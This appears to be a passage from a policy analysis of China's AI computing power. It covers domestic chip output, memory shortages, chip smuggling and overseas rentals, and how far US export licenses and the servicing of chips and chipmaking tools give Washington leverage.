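Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much computing power Chinese companies needed to train and run their models. He also got about 2.8 million. The match is somewhat reassuring, but it may be partly luck, because Corvino had to guess many of his inputs.

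### What limits Chinese production

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. They amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Nvidia will ship.

Other Chinese companies make many chips but add much less computing power than Huawei. Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, and about half came from companies other than Huawei. By ChinaTalk's count, chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and the smaller makers average only 0.17 H100-equivalents each. At that average, these companies would add perhaps 200,000 H100-equivalents in 2026.

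Export controls limit chipmaking in China by keeping out the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, therefore prints its finest circuits with older machines that must expose the same layer several times. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips.

Manufacturing yield, the share of processors that work, also affects how much computing power Chinese developers can get. Larger processors are more likely to contain a defect. Suppose, hypothetically, that SMIC's process leaves one fatal defect in every five square centimeters. A standard wafer has room for about 80 processors of the size used in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and about 21 of them would work. It has room for about 143 of the smaller processors used in the new Ascend 950, and about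 64 would work. The smaller design would yield about 80 percent more usable silicon per wafer, which is probably why Huawei chose it even though each finished chip is slower.

SMIC could make far more processors than Huawei can currently use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if SMIC made nothing else.

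The tightest limit is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build in stacks. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM. Huawei has therefore designed one version of the Ascend 950 to use slower, more plentiful memory. The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, converted at each chip's rated speed.

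| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only about a seventh of this computing power relies on Chinese HBM. That share should grow quickly, because SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. If it takes five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip, this memory would support Huawei chips equivalent to roughly 400,000 H100s in 2027. If Huawei also repeated its 2026 output of the 950PR, it would make about 800,000 H100-equivalents in all. That total would barely change from 2026, because the new Chinese memory would only replace the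 foreign memory Huawei had used up.

Huawei also appears to be short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026), but in early December it asked prospective customers for the chip to bring their own HBM (Peddie, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, 2026).

Estimates of Chinese output have risen substantially during 2026. In January, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) expected all Chinese makers together to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s that year. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone is more than twice that, largely because it includes the 950PR, which needs no HBM. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese chips will take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end AI chip market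 in 2026. That share is plausible for open sales inside China, but Chinese developers also use smuggled and rented chips.

### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

A typical smuggler finds a company in a country where the chips are legal, has it order servers for a data center there, and sends them on to China. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers this way. They allege that employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but they specify only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May of 2025.

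Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains that the orders should have looked odd because of how much power the servers would have needed. The buyer, reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON, would have needed more than 100 megawatts to run them, and all the data centers in Thailand together have only a few hundred.

Other cases are smaller. One American plea deal covers 1,776 H100s. Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation that may have involved about 10,000 chips. He has pleaded not guilty.

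The evidence against Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese customers, is harder to judge. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

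Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many were in the warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Storing chips in a warehouse does not prove smuggling, but a company that rents out computing power earns nothing from uninstalled chips. Until someone publishes serial numbers and locations, the number of smuggled chips could be anywhere from zero to about 50,000.

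If the missing chips went to China, they would outnumber the roughly 40,000 licensed H200s that Grunewald thinks had reached the mainland by early November. He also cites a report that Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, helped arrange $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Those 240,000 may include some of the missing chips.

Epoch AI used cases like these to estimate total smuggling in two ways. The first starts with the chips in known allegations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. It subtracts for allegations that may be false and adds for undetected smuggling, assuming investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling. The middle estimate is 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sells, and gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000.

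The share of smuggled chips that investigators find is largely a guess. If they find 80 percent, the true total is not far above the known number, but if they find 10 percent, it is ten times that number. A single new case can also change the estimate, as when Zakaria's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges became public.

Trade records give some independent evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds a similar mismatch with Taiwan and puts suspicious trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more. It also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.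 At the power use per chip assumed earlier for Hong Kong, that would be about 900,000 to 1.2 million H200s. This is toward the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025, but a high total is less surprising after another year of smuggling.

Nobody seems to have published a full estimate for 2026. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, so the comparison below assumes 500,000 a year. The $11 billion would have bought about that many if it had all been spent on eight-chip B200 servers at $400,000 each, though some surely went to ordinary servers.

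### Chips rented abroad

To estimate how many chips Chinese developers rent, Zakaria started with known sites, including a large ByteDance cluster that Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia, and applied a multiplier to account for unreported sites. The May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount anywhere from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is nearly all the computing power American cloud companies would have left after supplying American AI labs, so the true amount is almost certainly far lower.

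In October 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese companies would rent about 1 million H100-equivalents that year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). BIS restricted large rentals a few weeks later, so the forecast is now useful mainly as a guess at how much they would have rented without the rule.

### Where the estimate of 900,000 chips comes from

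Janet Egan and James Sanders estimated in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that China could buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents under the January cap. They published the estimate on January 16, three days after BIS released the rule, and Khawam used it in March.

They began with an estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. From the date the H200 went on sale, they judged that about 2 million of these were H200s. They added AMD's MI325X, worth another 97,000. They then assumed that 85 percent had gone to American users, since the United States had about that share of the world's AI computing power outside China. This gives

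(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000.

The 2 million figure is the least reliable, because Nvidia does not publish separate sales for the H100 and H200. If only 1.5 million were H200s, the cap would be about 680,000. The estimate also assumes that BIS licenses only the two chips subject to the tariff. CNAS puts the maximum at 2.3 million H200-equivalents if H100s and other eligible chips are included. *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* quotes Saif Khan, a former White House official, who told Reuters in January that the rule would allow about 2 million chips. He was probably counting more than the two taxed models.

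### Four cases compared

The November rule will have most of its effect in 2027, so the table compares the cases at the end of that year, in millions of H100-equivalents. It assumes Chinese makers other than Huawei produce 0.2 million in 2026 and 0.3 million in 2027, and that smuggling is the same in every case.

| | Full denial | Deliveries as they happened | Sales up to the cap | Position after November 2026 |
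|---|---|---|---|---|
| In China at the end of 2025 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Chinese-made, 2026 and 2027 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Smuggled, 2026 and 2027 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Licensed H200s | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rented abroad at the end of 2027 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **8.0** | **8.1** | **8.9** | **5.8** |
| Share of US capacity | 9% | 9% | 10% | 6% |

The first three cases leave renting unrestricted. The fourth assumes that Nvidia does not resume its licensed shipments and that BIS refuses most large rentals, leaving Chinese companies with about half the computing power they rented in 2026, mostly at small sites.

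The American figure is also an estimate. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in new computing power at about 2.5 times a year. If the total grows at the same rate, it would reach 50 million at the end of 2026 and 125 million a year later. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At that share, the country would have 36 million at the end of 2026 and 90 million at the end of 2027.

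The H200 decision affects Chinese developers' computing power less than restricting rentals does. Allowing sales up to the cap instead of denying every license adds 0.9 million H100-equivalents, while restricting rentals removes 2.3 million. If BIS had allowed sales up to the full cap but restricted rentals from the start, Chinese developers would end 2027 with 6.6 million H100-equivalents, fewer than if it had banned all sales and left rentals unrestricted.

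The H200s would have mattered more in 2026. At the end of that year, Chinese developers would have had 5.5 million H100-equivalents with the full cap of H200s, about a fifth more than the 4.6 million they would have had with no H200s.

The United States stays far ahead in all four cases, and chips are only part of the reason. American companies invested about ten times as much in data centers as Chinese companies did in 2025, according to a Rhodium Group estimate cited by the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2026). Chinese companies would have invested more if they could have bought better chips, but probably not ten times as much.

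The differences between the cases depend most on how much computing power Chinese companies rent. If they would have kept renting only 1 million H100-equivalents without the rule, the rule would remove 0.5 million instead of 2.3 million. The fourth case would be closer to the second if BIS approved most applications, or if developers moved some of their renting to the United States, where the rule does not appear to restrict it.

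Smuggling affects the totals more than the differences between cases, because it adds the same amount to every case. Using the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2025 would lower each total by about 0.4 million, and using the high end would raise it by about 0.9 million. In practice, the fourth case might have less smuggling than the others. Nanos and colleagues report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and smugglers relied on some of the same routes as rental companies.

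The estimate of Chinese production also affects these totals, but only a very large error in it would change the comparison with the United States. Doubling Chinese output in both years would raise the total in the fourth case to 8 million, still less than a tenth of American capacity.

### What the difference means for training

To train a leading model, a lab needs many good chips in one place, and the largest Chinese sites are well behind. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in the country but has only about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

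Losing rented Blackwell clusters could therefore hurt training more than the totals suggest. Distance seems unlikely to stop Chinese labs from using rented chips for large training runs, though Zakaria doubted they could because of the delay in sending data that far. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other, so it makes little difference that the engineers are in Beijing. The training data can be delivered on hard drives, as the engineers who carried them to Malaysia in 2025 showed.

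Nvidia's H200, a Hopper chip, would be a good replacement for the chips in American training clusters. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese labs with Hopper chips could build clusters as capable as American ones at about 50 percent higher cost.

Chinese chips are a less certain replacement. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If those chips were about as fast as the 910C, the cluster had the theoretical computing power of roughly 40,000 H100s. Chinese hardware can therefore probably now train a large model, but perhaps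 with more engineering work and wasted time than Nvidia's.

In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computation to train it.

### What it means for serving users

Chinese developers are better equipped to run trained models than totals based on calculating speed suggest, because running models depends heavily on memory bandwidth. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal about 220,000 H100s in calculating speed but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth.

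Even so, Chinese companies are short of chips for this work. At the Tsinghua meeting in January 2026, Alibaba's leading AI scientist said that meeting customers' demand used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. A lab this short of chips has to choose between serving its users and training its next model. More H20-class or Chinese chips would help with both, because they would serve users and free Nvidia's better chips for training.

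Agents (AI systems that work through long tasks on their own) make the choice harder, because one task can use as much computing power as many chatbot answers. A shortage may therefore first appear as higher prices, slower service or limits on use, even if the models score well on tests.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

Before November 2026, the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh expects the gap to grow to nine months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the possible upper end.

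Chinese labs trail American ones by months, a surprisingly small gap given that China has an eighth of the computing power of the United States. US computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so it passed China's present total more than two years ago. Chinese labs have kept up partly by using their chips efficiently and partly by learning from American work, including through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). American computing power is also divided among several labs and hundreds of millions of users, so no single training run gets more than a small part of it.

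Going from full denial to the full H200 cap raises the Chinese total at the end of 2027 by 11 percent, which is about six weeks of growth at the same rate. Going from open to restricted rental lowers it by 28 percent, or a little over four months of growth. Chinese models may not fall behind by the same amount, but the four-month figure is consistent with a gap that widens from between three and six months to nine months.

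If a Chinese lab falls behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to losing access to rented chips, because American labs moved to block distillation of their models in the same month that BIS restricted rentals.

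## How far licenses and maintenance give Washington leverage

Officials who defend H200 sales to China argue that customers' dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage. After a sale, it could withhold the next shipment, spare parts and repairs, software updates, or servicing of the machines that Chinese factories use to make their own chips. Washington can legally withhold most of these, but chips already installed would keep running for years. The harm and timing in the table are estimates.

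| What Washington could withhold | Main legal power | Likely harm | When it would be felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next shipment of chips | Refuse or revoke a license | Large for a company that is expanding | When its next cluster is due |
| Parts and repair | Suspend the exception that lets parts go without a license | A few percent of the installed chips each year | Over several years |
| Software and driver updates | Suspend the exception for bug fixes | Small at first | Months to years |
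| Servicing of chipmaking machines | Refuse licenses for parts and bar Americans from helping | Possibly large, because factories make fewer new chips | Weeks to months |

### What happens when BIS revokes a license

Suppose BIS has licensed the export of 10,000 H200s to the internet company near Beijing. It revokes the license when 6,000 have been delivered, 1,000 are in transit and 3,000 are still in the United States.

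If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revokes a license when 6,000 chips are in the data center, 1,000 are in transit and 3,000 have not shipped, the 3,000 cannot leave. The general prohibitions in *Part 736* of the export regulations forbid anyone to rely on a license after notice of its revocation. BIS can order the carrier to bring back the 1,000 chips in transit or unload them at any port on the way. The 6,000 stay in the data center, because the revocation rules in the March 2026 text of BIS's *Part 750* provide for stopping goods in transit but not for recovering goods that have arrived.

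The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revoke a license without warning the exporter or showing that anyone broke the rules. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) amended the revocation clause, it said it could also stop licensed exports in which the United States later has an interest, "including a foreign policy interest". BIS could therefore revoke H200 licenses just to put pressure on Beijing in a trade negotiation. An exporter would be unlikely to reverse that in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review.

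A false statement on the application has wider consequences, because it voids the license from the day BIS issued it. If the internet company had concealed a military customer, all 6,000 delivered chips would count as illegal exports, even if the exporter had believed the company. Anyone who knew this would break American law by servicing, financing, moving or using the chips. A server maker or bank that does business with the United States would have to avoid them, though a Chinese repair shop with no American ties could ignore the rule.

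### License conditions after delivery

BIS licenses chip exports up to a stated quantity and dollar value, and it can add conditions on how the buyer uses the chips. The exporter must tell the buyer in writing which conditions apply to the buyer. Breaking a condition violates the regulations, but BIS cannot easily punish a company in Beijing that has no property or staff that US authorities can reach.

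Spare parts give BIS a more practical way to enforce the conditions. Exporters can usually send parts without a new license under an exception for repairs. *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, as it stood in the government's online regulations (eCFR) in August 2026, limits this exception to goods that were exported lawfully and whose original conditions have not been violated. If the internet company let an undisclosed customer use its H200s in breach of its license, it would lose its lawful supply of parts.

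BIS can also add a condition to a license that every later replacement needs its own license. It would then make a new decision each time the data center had a breakdown. Licenses are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether those for H200s contain this condition.

License conditions last only as long as the export control does. If a later administration allowed H200s to go to China without a license, buyers would also be freed from the conditions on chips they already had.

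### The May 2026 guidance on installed chips

In May 2026 BIS could have cut off some installed chips but chose not to. That month it confirmed that Chinese-owned data centers abroad still needed licenses, and it probably suspected that some had received chips without them. The ban on servicing or using illegal exports could have applied to any such chips and to every company that maintained them.

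BIS wrote that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their chips. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance neither defines a bona fide operator nor gives a timeline.

The vagueness is useful to BIS because an operator that might lose its repair service at any time has a reason to cooperate with investigators and turn away suspicious customers. But BIS probably also held back because a sudden cutoff would have disrupted data centers in friendly countries, including their customers with no connection to China. Withdrawing the assurance would create the same problem.

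### What the repair exception allows

The repair exception lets an exporter replace a failed part with one of the same kind. The old part must be destroyed or sent back. A replacement may not improve the machine, so exporters cannot repair an H200 server with B200s. The exception covers replacing worn parts inside a server, but not replacing a whole server that has worn out from normal use. Exporters also cannot send parts for a customer to keep as spares, except to refill a stock that BIS authorized with the original shipment.

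The December 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* allowed this exception for advanced AI chips going to China and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. The November 2026 rule on rented chips amended Part 740, but the bureau mentions no change to repairs in its summary.

BIS can suspend the exception without notice on national-security or foreign-policy grounds. It can also rule out all license exceptions for sales involving a particular company by adding that company to the Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose reliability BIS has been unable to confirm.

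### A fleet of 10,000 chips without parts

How much this would hurt depends on how often chips fail permanently, and public data on that are poor. The best-known figures come from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 model. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and blamed 148 on faulty GPUs and 72 on the GPUs' memory. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would cause an interruption in a year.

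A more recent study, *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) by Cui and colleagues, covers 1,056 Nvidia chips operated at the University of Illinois over two and a half years. The H100s had memory errors about three times as often as the older A100s, although their other critical hardware was more reliable. The researchers estimated that a large system needs about 5 percent extra capacity to make up for chips out of service.

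Neither figure is a rate of permanent failure, because operators can often fix a fault by restarting the machine or resetting the chip. As a permanent rate, 9 percent is probably too high for a fleet in its first few years, though old chips may fail more often. This example assumes that 5 percent of working chips fail permanently each year, with 2 and 9 percent as alternatives. If a company starts with N chips and a share f fails each year, it has N × (1 − f)^t left after t years without parts.

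| Permanent failures per year | Working after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Capacity lost after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9,800 | 9,604 | 9,412 | 6% |
| 5% | 9,500 | 9,025 | 8,574 | 14% |
| 9% | 9,100 | 8,281 | 7,536 | 25% |

These figures assume that technicians can combine working chips from broken servers. If they couldn't, and one dead chip made a server useless, the losses would be far higher. Each server holds eight H200s, so at a 5 percent annual failure rate, 66 percent of servers (0.95^8) would still be complete after one year and 29 percent after three.

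Chinese technicians can repair Nvidia chips. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing banned models, and that one of them fixed up to 500 chips a month. At that pace it could fix up to 6,000 a year, the number that would break in a fleet of 120,000 at the 5 percent annual failure rate. That fleet would be larger than Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China, which the earlier estimate puts at about 110,000 at most. Repair shops can also salvage parts from chips they cannot fix.

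Smuggling is further evidence that withholding maintenance gives Washington limited leverage. Chinese companies have hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips for which they cannot lawfully get American parts or service, and they still pay high prices for more.

A growing company would lose far more chips if new shipments stopped than if it couldn't get parts. Suppose the internet company planned to add 10,000 H200s a year and have 40,000 after three years. Without new shipments it would have 10,000, which is 30,000 fewer than planned. Losing access to parts as well would take away about 1,400 more, leaving 8,574.

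Parts matter even less for China as a whole. It had legally imported about 460,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and licensed H200s have added perhaps 100,000. If 5 percent of all these chips failed each year and nobody could repair them, Chinese developers would lose about 28,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 0.6 percent of what they have.

Washington's leverage works much faster on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the operator can cut off a customer the same day. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies were renting about 1 million H100-equivalents, roughly ten times the computing power of the licensed H200s.

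### Software and driver updates

An AI chip needs a driver, which lets a computer's operating system control it, and libraries, which translate a developer's code into instructions for the chip. Nvidia updates both regularly. The updates fix errors, close security holes and often make new kinds of models run faster.

A separate exception covers bug fixes for software that an exporter supplied lawfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires these updates to be "limited to correction of errors", and they may not add new functions. The December 2025 rules made this exception available for software related to AI chips in China, and BIS can suspend it as easily as the exception for parts.

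Enforcing a cutoff would be difficult. Anyone can download many of Nvidia's drivers and libraries from its website, and a Chinese company could get copies through a partner in another country. BIS also generally does not control software that its maker has made publicly available. Washington would have to persuade Nvidia to put its downloads behind identity checks, which would annoy millions of legitimate users.

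Even a successful cutoff would not stop the chips, because the installed software would still work. Labs would have problems when a new type of model needed newer libraries, or when someone found a serious security flaw. Large Chinese labs have engineers who can write much of the missing code. DeepSeek, for example, has published its own low-level software for Nvidia chips. A small company that relies on Nvidia's support would have more trouble.

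Washington would have more leverage if chips needed regular permission from their maker to keep working. Nvidia has said that its chips have no kill switch and that adding one would be a mistake. If American lawmakers required one, Beijing would have a strong reason to ban the chips altogether.

### Servicing of chipmaking machines

Machines that print or etch circuits need frequent adjustment and a steady supply of parts. Toolmakers often station engineers in customers' factories, and output and quality can fall within weeks when those engineers leave.

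The law is also stricter for chipmaking machines than for AI chips. The exceptions for repairs and bug fixes do not cover the most sensitive machines, or their software and technology, when sent to China. Since October 2022, Americans have also needed a license to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if the goods involved contain nothing American. A 2023 revision refined that restriction to stop US companies from supporting advanced Chinese chipmaking, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

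Losing American service can set a Chinese factory back without closing it. American toolmakers began pulling their staff out of Yangtze Memory (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, within days of the October 2022 rules. YMTC had to delay its expansion and look for Chinese equipment. But by early 2025 the research firm TechInsights had found flash memory from YMTC that was among the most advanced on the market.

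If a loss of service cut Chinese production of AI chips by 10 percent, developers would lose about 108,000 H100-equivalents a year at the 2026 rate, roughly the computing power of all the licensed H200s delivered so far. The effect would depend on which factory lost its engineers. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory rather than processors, so a slowdown at the memory maker CXMT would hurt much more than one at SMIC.

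Washington does not control all of this service, because the Dutch company ASML and several Japanese companies maintain many of the most important machines. Without support from the Dutch and Japanese governments, the servicing restrictions in the pending defense bill could cause a dispute with these allies before they caused any harm in China.

### Annual licenses for Samsung and SK Hynix

Washington has shown how to make maintenance subject to regular government decisions, but it did so with two companies from South Korea, an ally. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian. Until the end of 2025, both had "validated end user" status, which let those plants receive American chipmaking equipment without a license for each shipment.

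BIS announced in August 2025 that it would end this status. It said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. It expected the change to add about 1,000 license applications a year, which would have been a heavy burden for both BIS and the companies.

The two sides settled on annual licenses. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the AI hardware installer Introl, reports that Samsung and SK Hynix now submit a plan each year listing the equipment they need, and BIS approves it for that year. It also reports that the approvals for 2026 came one day before the old status expired.

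An annual license gives Washington more influence than a standing permission because it expires unless officials renew it. Companies also cannot plan a large investment in a factory when they do not know whether it will get parts the following year. But the pressure falls mainly on Seoul, and a stoppage would reduce the world's supply of memory chips, which was already short in 2026. Officials would therefore find it hard to let these licenses lapse.

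BIS could use the same method for H200s by issuing small licenses that expire after one year instead of the usual four. Chinese buyers would have to keep reapplying and would have more reason to look for another supplier.

### The H20 stop of 2025

The best test of withholding chips came in April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. That quarter, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s.

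The effect on Chinese companies is harder to see. They had bought heavily in the preceding months, and Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the same quarter before sales stopped. Three months without new chips is also a short time, since a company can postpone a new cluster and keep using the ones it has.

In mid-July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licenses for the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then called the chip "a negotiating chip" that the United States had used in trade talks. A month earlier he had told Congress that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. Either the administration had used the H20 for leverage all along, or it described the reversal that way afterward. Nvidia's chief executive had also lobbied hard for the sales, so a bargain with Beijing may not have been the main reason for the reversal.

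If Washington allowed H20 sales as part of a bargain, its offer soon lost its value. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the chip and Nvidia sold very few, so a threat to stop those sales again would have had little force.

### The ban on chip-design software

In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens restricting sales of chip-design software to China. Together, the three companies supplied most of that software in the country. Engineers cannot lay out a modern chip without it, and suppliers usually license it for a limited period. A customer may therefore lose the use of the software when its license expires, whereas a customer that buys an H200 owns the chip.

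BIS lifted the restrictions in early July, after about five weeks, as part of a trade agreement. Chinese designers probably lost little work, though some projects were interrupted. A longer ban was a serious threat because Chinese alternatives could not yet handle every step of designing an advanced chip.

The ban kept hurting the American side after it ended. In September 2025 Synopsys reported weak results and partly blamed the restrictions, which it said had disrupted new chip designs in China. Its shares fell by more than a third in a day, although it also had problems unrelated to China. A Chinese designer affected by the five-week ban would have had good reason to try a domestic supplier for its next project.

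### Rare earths

Washington dropped the software ban because Beijing also had leverage. China processes most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and other products. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it did not have enough magnets.

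A carmaker has to stop production when its stock of magnets runs out, while a data center can keep working without new chips. Beijing can therefore cause visible harm faster than Washington can, even though advanced chips may matter more in the long run.

The two governments had a similar dispute that autumn. On September 29 BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by one or more of them, with their stakes added together (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule could have cut off thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On October 9 Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths, with worldwide reach.

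After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule until November 9, 2026. In return, China suspended its October controls and agreed to issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The deal removed some Chinese controls dating from 2023, so it left Washington slightly better off than before September.

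The export controls had bargaining value, since Beijing made a concession to have one suspended. But in both disputes, Washington used them largely to undo Chinese measures taken in response to US ones. These cases offer little evidence that it could have won concessions on other issues, such as Chinese military research or support for Russia.

### The end of H200 shipments

Nvidia's halt in November 2026 was a strange test of leverage because Washington did not publicly order it or ask for anything in return. The timing would have suited a bargain. The day before Nvidia disclosed the halt, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year during "a fragile truce on trade", according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The rule on rented chips came out the same day.

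If Chinese companies had come to depend on H200s, Beijing would have had a reason to seek their return. But it had been keeping most of them out of the mainland, so it had little basis for complaining that it was not getting more. Its response will be more informative if Chinese developers also lose access to large numbers of rented chips. That could happen from February 2027, when data centers already serving those developers will need a license to continue.

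The halt also showed that Washington shares this leverage with Nvidia, because the government can license a sale but cannot easily make a company ship the chips. An American negotiator who wanted to offer Beijing more H200s would now also need Nvidia's agreement.

### Whether Washington would use its leverage, and for how long

Threatening to withhold chips gives Washington leverage only if Beijing wants to admit them. Introl reports that Chinese authorities told customs agents in January 2026 not to let Nvidia's H200s into the country, and that suppliers of parts for the chips paused production. Beijing has since let in small batches, but lowering the American limit on sales has no effect as long as Beijing holds purchases below that limit.

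Threats to cut off supplies also encourage the other side to find substitutes, as the United States has tried to do in the rare-earth dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for its rare earths for ten years. Chinese buyers have responded to American controls in the same way, giving Huawei orders and engineering help that it might not otherwise have received, so each cutoff makes the next one less effective.

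Huawei is still far behind Nvidia, so Chinese developers will probably want American chips for several more years, and Washington can still threaten to withhold them. Washington has the most to gain from a credible threat during those years, which is also when refusing to sell at all would hurt Chinese developers most.

A government that profits from sales may also be reluctant to stop them, though here politics is a stronger motive than money. The duty on these chips brings in very little compared with the more than $5 trillion the federal government collects each year. But Nvidia lobbied for the sales, investors dislike sudden write-downs, and a president who wants a trade deal has a reason to avoid a new dispute. In 2025 the administration reversed its halt on H20 sales in about three months and its software ban in five weeks.

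The administration issued its November 2026 rule restricting rented chips just as the president set off to meet Xi, so Beijing cannot assume that Washington will always give way. But Beijing also cannot be sure that a concession would bring the chips back, because Congress, Nvidia or the next president might still stop the sales.
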